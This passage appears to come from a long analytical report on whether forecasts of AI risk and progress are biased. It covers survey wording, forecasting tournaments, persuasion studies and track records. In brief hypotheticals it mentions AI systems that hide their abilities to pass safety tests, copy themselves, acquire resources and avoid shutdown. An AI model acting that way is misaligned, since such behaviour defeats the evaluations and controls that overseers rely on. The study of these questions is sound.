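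*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same effect in 2023. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who named years put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The formats were assigned at random, and a difference in the same direction appeared in all three surveys up to 2023, so this isn't noise. At least one format gives biased answers. AI Impacts combines the two, which is a reasonable compromise, but the published date still depends partly on the mix of questions.

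Changing the description of the milestone made a bigger difference. Some researchers were asked about "full automation of labor," when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so this should happen at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

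This may not be purely a framing effect. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers answered the question about occupations after questions on four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and after trying to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise could work like unpacking, by reminding people of reasons why full automation might take a long time. If those reasons are good, it might also have improved their forecasts.

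A seventy-year difference in dates could have only a small effect on estimates of AI risk. Suppose the later date lowers someone's probability of human-level AI by 2100 from 80% to 40%, and they think extinction by then is possible only if such AI arrives. Their estimate of AI risk would fall by half, which is about one of the eight doublings between the concerned person and the skeptic.

### Asking researchers about extinction

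Researchers' answers about extinction varied much less from question to question. The 2023 survey asked about extinction or equally bad outcomes in four ways. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome a probability of at least 10%. The median was 5% on three questions and 10% on the fourth, a difference of 0.75 in log-odds, or roughly a doubling of the odds.

The question with the 10% median was also narrower than one of the others. It asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. A different random group was asked about the same outcomes caused by AI in any way, and their median was 5%. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again. As with the earthquake and the flood, the added cause may have misled people or reminded them of something they had overlooked. The real effect may be smaller than a doubling,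 because people like round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys argues that the result is robust because thousands of researchers gave similar answers to four different questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but mentions that another group of researchers got 2% with a similar question. These are good reasons to think that rewording the question wouldn't bring researchers' estimates down to the skeptic's 0.1%. But all four questions asked for percentages, so if that format inflates small probabilities, it could have inflated all four answers.

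### Months of argument

Unlike a question's wording, a good argument should change people's estimates, and the tournament was designed to test whether it would. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they saw the arguments of another mixed team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the process was meant to reward persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

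Few people changed their minds. On AI-caused extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, and the experts' odds went from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. All of this convergence came from the experts, since the superforecasters' drop alone would have widened the gap slightly.

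Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. He says the experts may have responded to news that more people were working on AI safety rather than to the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone being persuaded.

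The lack of persuasion is hard to interpret too. Some arguments were poor. Karger recalls an expert who cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. Several participants blamed the format, which had people leave each other comments on a website. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, usually waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten their reasoning by then. Neither group could win the argument by pointing to its accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

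The institute's later project with eleven concerned experts and eleven skeptics fixed some of these problems, and its participants still barely changed their estimates. So estimates from people who have thought hard about AI risk are fairly stable under argument. Strong bias and excellent reasons would both make someone hard to persuade, so we can't tell from this stability whose estimates to trust.

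### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* affected the people who attended. About 180 people came. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. People answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 people.

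The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed AI largely without outside interference. People picked one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

This makes the effect look larger than it was. 61% of people chose the same range both times, while 29 people went up and six went down. When the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about 0.26 in log-odds. The concerned experts in the institute's project shifted by a similar amount in the opposite direction over eight weeks.

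The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

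A skeptic might say that the talk worked only on people who didn't know the replies to its arguments, while someone concerned about AI risk might say that the others had already taken the arguments into account. The second explanation would be more convincing if people who knew the arguments had started with higher estimates, but familiarity and initial estimates had no significant correlation. The downward shift among the self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, which is too few to support either side.

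The audience was also unusually worried about AI even before the talk. 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of US voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The audience's initial median of about 50% was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though only the audience was asked to assume that companies would face little interference.

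The ranges would also have hidden much of the change in any skeptics' estimates. The lowest range was "under 5%," so someone who moved from 0.1% to 4% would have ticked the same box both times, although their odds had risen more than fortyfold.

Soares had a stake in the result. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the danger of advanced AI, and he both gave the talk and co-wrote the evaluation of it. Kestin was on stage with him. The paper openly discusses self-selection and the pressure people may have felt to agree with the talk, but its limitations section doesn't discuss the authors' own interest. If an AI company had measured how reassuring its chief executive was, a concerned reader would want someone else to repeat the study, and this study needs repeating for the same reason.

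Even if the talk did change people's minds, this wouldn't show that their estimates were wrong before or after it. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But someone swayed by a good speaker would probably become more confident too. A second event with a skeptical speaker would help distinguish between these explanations. If newcomers left that event with estimates 12 points lower, their estimates would depend largely on whom they happened to hear first.

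### Headlines

There was also no control group at Harvard. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) effectively had one in their University of Zurich experiments, which randomly assigned over 10,000 people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its harms to society today, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about present harms.

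Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly sure the headlines caused the difference. This gives some support to the idea that coverage can raise people's fear of AI, which the evidence on causes of death had left in doubt. But people can become more concerned without raising their probability estimates, and reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from watching films and reading novels for years.

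A headline can also contain information. A reader who learns from it that prominent scientists fear extinction has a reason to raise their estimate at least a little. To test the skeptic's explanation, an experiment would need to give everyone the same facts and vary only how vividly it presented them.

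## Do gaps between groups show who is biased?

When the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended, the concerned group's median estimate of AI risk was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 208 times the skeptics'. A gap between two groups has several possible causes, though each group could read this one as a measure of the other's bias.

In the log-odds model described earlier, an estimate is the value someone would have reached by weighing their evidence correctly (θ), plus bias (b), plus noise (e). Subtracting the skeptics' estimate (S) from the concerned group's (C) gives

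5.34 = (θ_C − θ_S) + (b_C − b_S) + (e_C − e_S)

where 5.34 is the natural logarithm of 208. Suppose both groups had the same evidence and the same priors, so that θ is the same for both, and ignore the noise. Their biases must then differ by 5.34, but this could happen in any of these ways, among others:

| Concerned group's odds | Skeptics' odds | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 208 times too high | Correct | 0.12% |
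| 14 times too high | 14 times too low | 1.7% |
| Correct | 208 times too low | 20% |
| 2,080 times too high | 10 times too high | 0.012% |
| 3 times too low | 624 times too low | 43% |

All five rows fit the data equally well. In the last two, both groups err in the same direction, and whatever bias they share cancels out of the gap. For instance, if asking for percentages inflates everyone's estimates of small risks, comparing the groups won't reveal it. If the groups had different evidence or priors, some or all of the 5.34 comes from θ, and it's possible that neither group is biased.

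The size of the gap also depends on whom the researchers invited. They picked skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament, and looked for concerned people whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The odds given by two people exactly at those limits would differ by a factor of 11. In the tournament, where the institute hadn't chosen people by their estimates, the AI experts' odds of extinction were only about 8 times the superforecasters'.

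Neither group has a single view that one bias could explain. The skeptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of about 20,000 in odds, and the concerned group's ranged from 2.4% to 55%. The highest estimate among the skeptics was close to the lowest in the concerned group.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested four explanations for the gap. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of their report in 2025.)

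**The groups hadn't understood each other.** In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many tournament participants were new to the arguments about AI and hadn't had time to absorb them. The 2023 project was meant to give people enough time. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

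The researchers call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. Each side could list most of the other's best arguments, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics had themselves argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to go extinct, so they may have missed something important.

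Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to forecast 33 events that might happen by 2030, and to say how each would change their estimate of AI risk. One of the best questions for explaining the disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. But a typical pair from opposite groups differed by 22.7 percentage points in their estimates of AI risk, and learning the answer would be expected to shrink that gap by only about 1.2 points. The researchers conclude that the events they examined explain little of the disagreement.

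A person's current estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a skeptic who puts AI risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%.

The answers were also noisy. One question was whether AIs would kill people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, such incidents were among the events that would most raise their median estimate of AI risk, but when they spent about an hour, the same incidents would have lowered it. If the incidents happened, one of these participants would have put the risk at 90% and another at 6%.

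**They expected different things in the long run.** This explanation did better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed about how soon this would become dangerous. The researchers asked about bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe drop in well-being.

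| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. Over the whole thousand years, the groups put the probability of bad outcomes at 40% and 30%, a difference in odds of only a factor of 1.6.

These answers count against some popular bias arguments. People who couldn't imagine an AI disaster, or couldn't bear to, would be unlikely to give one a 30% chance. General pessimism doesn't fit the concerned group well either, since they gave a 2% chance to a severe drop in well-being by 2100 from human misuse of AI, while the skeptics gave it 4%. A bias about timing could still explain the gap, such as an exaggerated sense that the world changes slowly or that everything is about to change. It is also easy to be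 pessimistic about the year 2900, because such a distant forecast doesn't require anyone to act.

**The two groups had different worldviews.** Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would survive alongside something smarter, given that humans had driven many large mammals to extinction. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

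Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups do seem to differ in this way. They don't know why, but they mention knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. They also say that so little convergence raises the question of how much people's beliefs come from "potentially non-epistemic factors," meaning influences other than evidence and argument, and cite research on motivated reasoning. But the project didn't measure those factors, so it gives no estimate of either group's bias.

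### Who ends up in each group

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Some people may have become worried at the meetups, and others may have gone because they were already worried. Either could help explain why the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, but wouldn't show that the experts' estimates were too high, because people can also hear good arguments at a meetup.

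The figures do limit how much attendance alone could explain. Suppose attendees' log-odds are higher by a fixed amount, and the AI experts attended as often as the other experts. The two groups' attendance rates differ by 33 percentage points, so the average gap between them would be about a third of that amount. To produce an eightfold gap, attendees' odds would have to be more than 500 times those of otherwise similar people, which is a larger difference than the one between the groups the institute chose for their disagreement. Attendance may still indicate friendships, reading and jobs that influence people more than a meetup does.

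The experts' much higher dropout rate could have lowered their median forecast, if the most worried ones left. A commenter on the announcement suspected that selection had instead raised it, because joining a forecasting tournament is a strange choice for an expert, and those who join and stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The dropout rates fit both accounts. Comparing the first forecasts of people who left with those of people who stayed would help decide between them, but it would only show whether the sample was typical of experts, not whether experts reason well.

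The 2023 project's organizers also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so skeptics may be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and it isn't obvious that either trait would make someone's estimate of AI risk more accurate.

Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Participants' answers probably depend partly on something unrelated to AI, such as temperament, a view of how well societies handle emergencies, or a habit of writing down large numbers. But the correlation doesn't show who is wrong, because people who underrate every catastrophe contribute to it just as much as people who overrate every one.

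The institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, this contrast almost disappears in odds:

| Extinction by 2100 caused by | Experts in that field | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |

The second ratio is rough because it is based on only about a dozen nuclear experts. Still, a skeptic who blames the AI experts' estimates on science fiction about robots needs another explanation for the nuclear experts' estimates. Perhaps specialists overrate the dangers they study, superforecasters underrate extinction from any cause, or specialists know more.

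### Employers and insiders

Comparing people by employer seems more promising, because we can predict which way money would bias them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the medians from industry and academia matched, which is some evidence against a large effect of working in industry. But equal medians can hide effects that cancel out. For example, a salary might make people in industry less worried, while close contact with the newest systems might make them more worried.

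Insiders often know more than outsiders and also have more at stake in the answer. Among the tournament's experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of superforecasters. That work gave them knowledge, but also careers and professional ties that depend on the risks being worth studying.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults many of the same questions in August 2026. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults, an odds ratio of about 16. Over half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030.

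Incentives could explain the gap, since Anthropic's employees benefit if investors and customers expect rapid progress. Selection could also explain it, because people who expected little from AI would be less likely to apply for a job there. Or the employees may know something that the public doesn't. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so any advantage the employees have is probably in judging how fast it is improving.

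In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. An AI company's employees have a reason to deny that link, so the fact that they didn't counts against a simple explanation based on motives. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the job market. Motives could still have influenced how much progress the employees expected, and Anthropic ran the survey itself.

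These questions were about AI's abilities and its effect on jobs, so the gap can't be carried over to extinction. Whether insiders are more or less worried than the public also depends on the question. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin about surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than a wary public. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people who build AI fear it could severely damage or destroy humanity, while most people find it only modestly useful. A critic could use these reports to accuse insiders of either optimism or alarmism, but both reports could be right if insiders expect AI to have larger effects, good and bad, than the public does.

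People also tend to apply arguments from incentives to those who don't have the incentive. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes an editorial in *Nature* for suggesting that talk of an all-powerful AI helps tech firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Such talk may help them, but that doesn't explain why Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, is worried. The article argues that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss concerns like his so confidently.

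### Motivated reasoning or different priors?

Someone who gives a piece of evidence little weight may be engaged in motivated reasoning, or may be reasoning honestly from different background beliefs.

Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a skeptic thinks there is a 0.12% chance. The system then passes a safety test. Both are sure that a safe system would pass. The concerned person thinks a dangerous one would have an 80% chance of passing, because it could hide what it can do, while the skeptic puts that chance at 10%. By Bayes' rule, the concerned person's estimate falls to 17% and the skeptic's to 0.012%. The ratio between their odds grows from 208 to almost 1,700, although both have followed the rule exactly.

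It will look to the skeptic as if the concerned person has explained away good news. That might be true, since someone who wanted to stay afraid could also have settled on 80%. But someone who sincerely thinks such tests are easy to fool would update in the same way, so the update doesn't show which kind of person this is.

A partisan who rejects a study may be protecting their party or may just trust different sources, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this problem in 2019 for research on opinions about climate change, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised it in 2020 for research on political beliefs.

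In the 2023 project, participants said how their estimate of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise it, eight would lower it, and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI this useful would soon be dangerous. The concerned group itself split six to five, with six expecting to lower their estimates. If the growth happens, someone could accuse either side of twisting the evidence, but the participants had already disagreed beforehand about what it would mean.

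Concerned people and skeptics may picture different events when asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down. A concerned person might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine something that only technically counts as resistance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the views of 111 AI experts formed two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. An expert who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally interpret a refusal to shut down as a bug.

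The institute's researchers have explained the lack of persuasion in both ways. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) lean toward something like motivated reasoning in the 2022 tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views once there was little danger of embarrassing feedback. All five also co-wrote the report on the 2023 project, which attributes the lack of persuasion to the groups having "started with different priors" and gaining little new evidence about AI from talking.

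Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. You'd expect this pattern if people indulge their fears when nobody can check their forecasts, but also if they honestly think that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more capable AI won't be.

The same people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is better evidence of a bias, because the researchers could compare the guesses with the real answers. But the mistake was about other people's views rather than AI itself, and someone whose friends are all worried could easily make it without any wish to be right. The skeptics might have made the opposite mistake, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention whether they did.

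Six of the eleven concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates of the risk, and none raised them. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, which divides the odds by 3.5. These changes count against the idea that the concerned participants were determined to stay afraid, though they don't show that the participants weighed everything else fairly.

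Researchers have underestimated people's openness to evidence before. They often attributed belief in conspiracy theories to motivated reasoning and assumed that evidence could hardly change it. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites work in which a conversation with an AI, using evidence tailored to each believer, produced a large and lasting drop in belief. The participants in the 2023 project also got tailored arguments, for eight weeks, but few new facts about AI.

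However, someone with a different prior may still be biased. They could have formed it years ago through motivated reasoning and updated it honestly ever since. One commenter on the 2023 project suggested checking whether concerned people also trust long theoretical arguments about other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, that looks like special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. To allow for this, a study could use debates in which the same people defend precedent. The institute has proposed studying whether the difference between the groups also appears in other debates.

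## Does the forecasting record show which way people err?

Forecasts with known outcomes can show which of two groups is biased, if there are enough of them to see whether people tend to miss in one direction. A gap between the groups isn't enough to show this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened but erred systematically in some highly consequential areas.

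Most of the AI forecasting questions that have resolved are about how well systems score on tests. They are the best available measure of which way people err, but they only measure errors about AI progress. Someone could predict every test score correctly and still misjudge whether a very capable AI system would be dangerous.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. AI did better than most participants expected on four of those 38. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

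| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

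A single event with a 9.7% forecast wouldn't prove much. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on large language models improving quickly. If they amount to only one surprise, the average probabilities are a better guide, and they favor the experts by a factor of only 2.5.

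Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI result could therefore mean that experts understood AI better, or that specialists expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress quickly.

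Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue." Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

The most accurate forecasters did not agree about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither camp can claim that good forecasters side with it. However, 38 questions on mixed subjects measure skill only roughly, which could hide a modest correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters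 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Forecasters in other contests from these years also underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH and MMLU. AI later scored 50.3% on MATH, in the far tail of their predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters' predictions were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

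### Predictions that came too early

Skeptics can point to a longer record. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Fifteen had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. About 36% of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, has called twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change." A date that close makes the predictor's work seem relevant, but is too far away for anyone to refute during the predictor's career.

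Armstrong and Sotala didn't expect predictions of when human-level AI will arrive to be very accurate. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but people making these predictions get no feedback for decades. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong summarizes later work with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They found that experts were generally overconfident.

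But the fifteen failures don't show which way people err on average. Until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be shown wrong. A 1960 prediction of AI by 1980 has already failed, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2500 is wrong, even if AI will arrive in 2047. The people who publish predictions are also a selected group, since many of them chose to work on AI because they thought it was important. And a habit of always saying "twenty years" gave dates that were too early in 1960 but will give dates that are too late once AI is less than twenty years away.

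Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions by experts and non-experts looked the same, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, taking a record of how people had arrived at their predictions for a record of who was an expert. They agreed with the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by type of predictor, the groups differed. Of the predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Selection could explain the difference, but the AGI researchers could also have known something the others didn't.

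### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, once collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. The dates reportedly matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* generalized this into the "Maes-Garreau law," which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. This is an accusation of wishful thinking, driven by a supposed wish to avoid dying. Nobody kept Maes's data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, but unlike most accusations of bias, this one implies a particular pattern in the predicted dates.

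Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They compared 55 predictions with the estimated date of each predictor's death. Only 12 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

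AI Impacts also tested the law by comparing people's ages with their predictions. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten. In an edited version of the same data, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was −0.017, practically zero.

The law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would. These tests also provide little evidence about people who are worried about AI, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to hope it comes before they die of old age. But they are evidence against a popular explanation of why enthusiasts expect AI soon. AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it earlier.

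### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted.

The panel has mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that an OpenAI model did so soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. In spring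 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1 before the survey closed.

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in concluding that others underestimated progress. But he also counts his own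 forecast as too low, since he had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. So people can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how much it has changed the world so far.

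Some concerned forecasters made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own work and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, so a year's worth of predicted progress took about sixteen months.

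AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, makes the optimists look much worse. Four of the five predictions it has settled failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions," and people don't get much attention for predicting that little will happen. A critic can therefore make people seem to expect too much of AI by collecting promises like these, or too little by collecting survey medians.

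The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that over nine months superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms about 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, the group that had underestimated AI the most in 2022.

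### When the forecast is about harm

Progress on tests is only distantly related to catastrophe, but a few forecasts about biological weapons are more relevant. In 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that an OpenAI model had matched such a team by April 2025.

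The next study found the opposite error. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly chose which of them could use AI in addition to the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

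| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The models of mid-2025 did better on virology tests than people expected, but in a trial they were less useful than expected to beginners doing lab work. Whether people seem to have underestimated or overestimated the danger therefore depends on whether one looks only at the test scores or only at the trial. The trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

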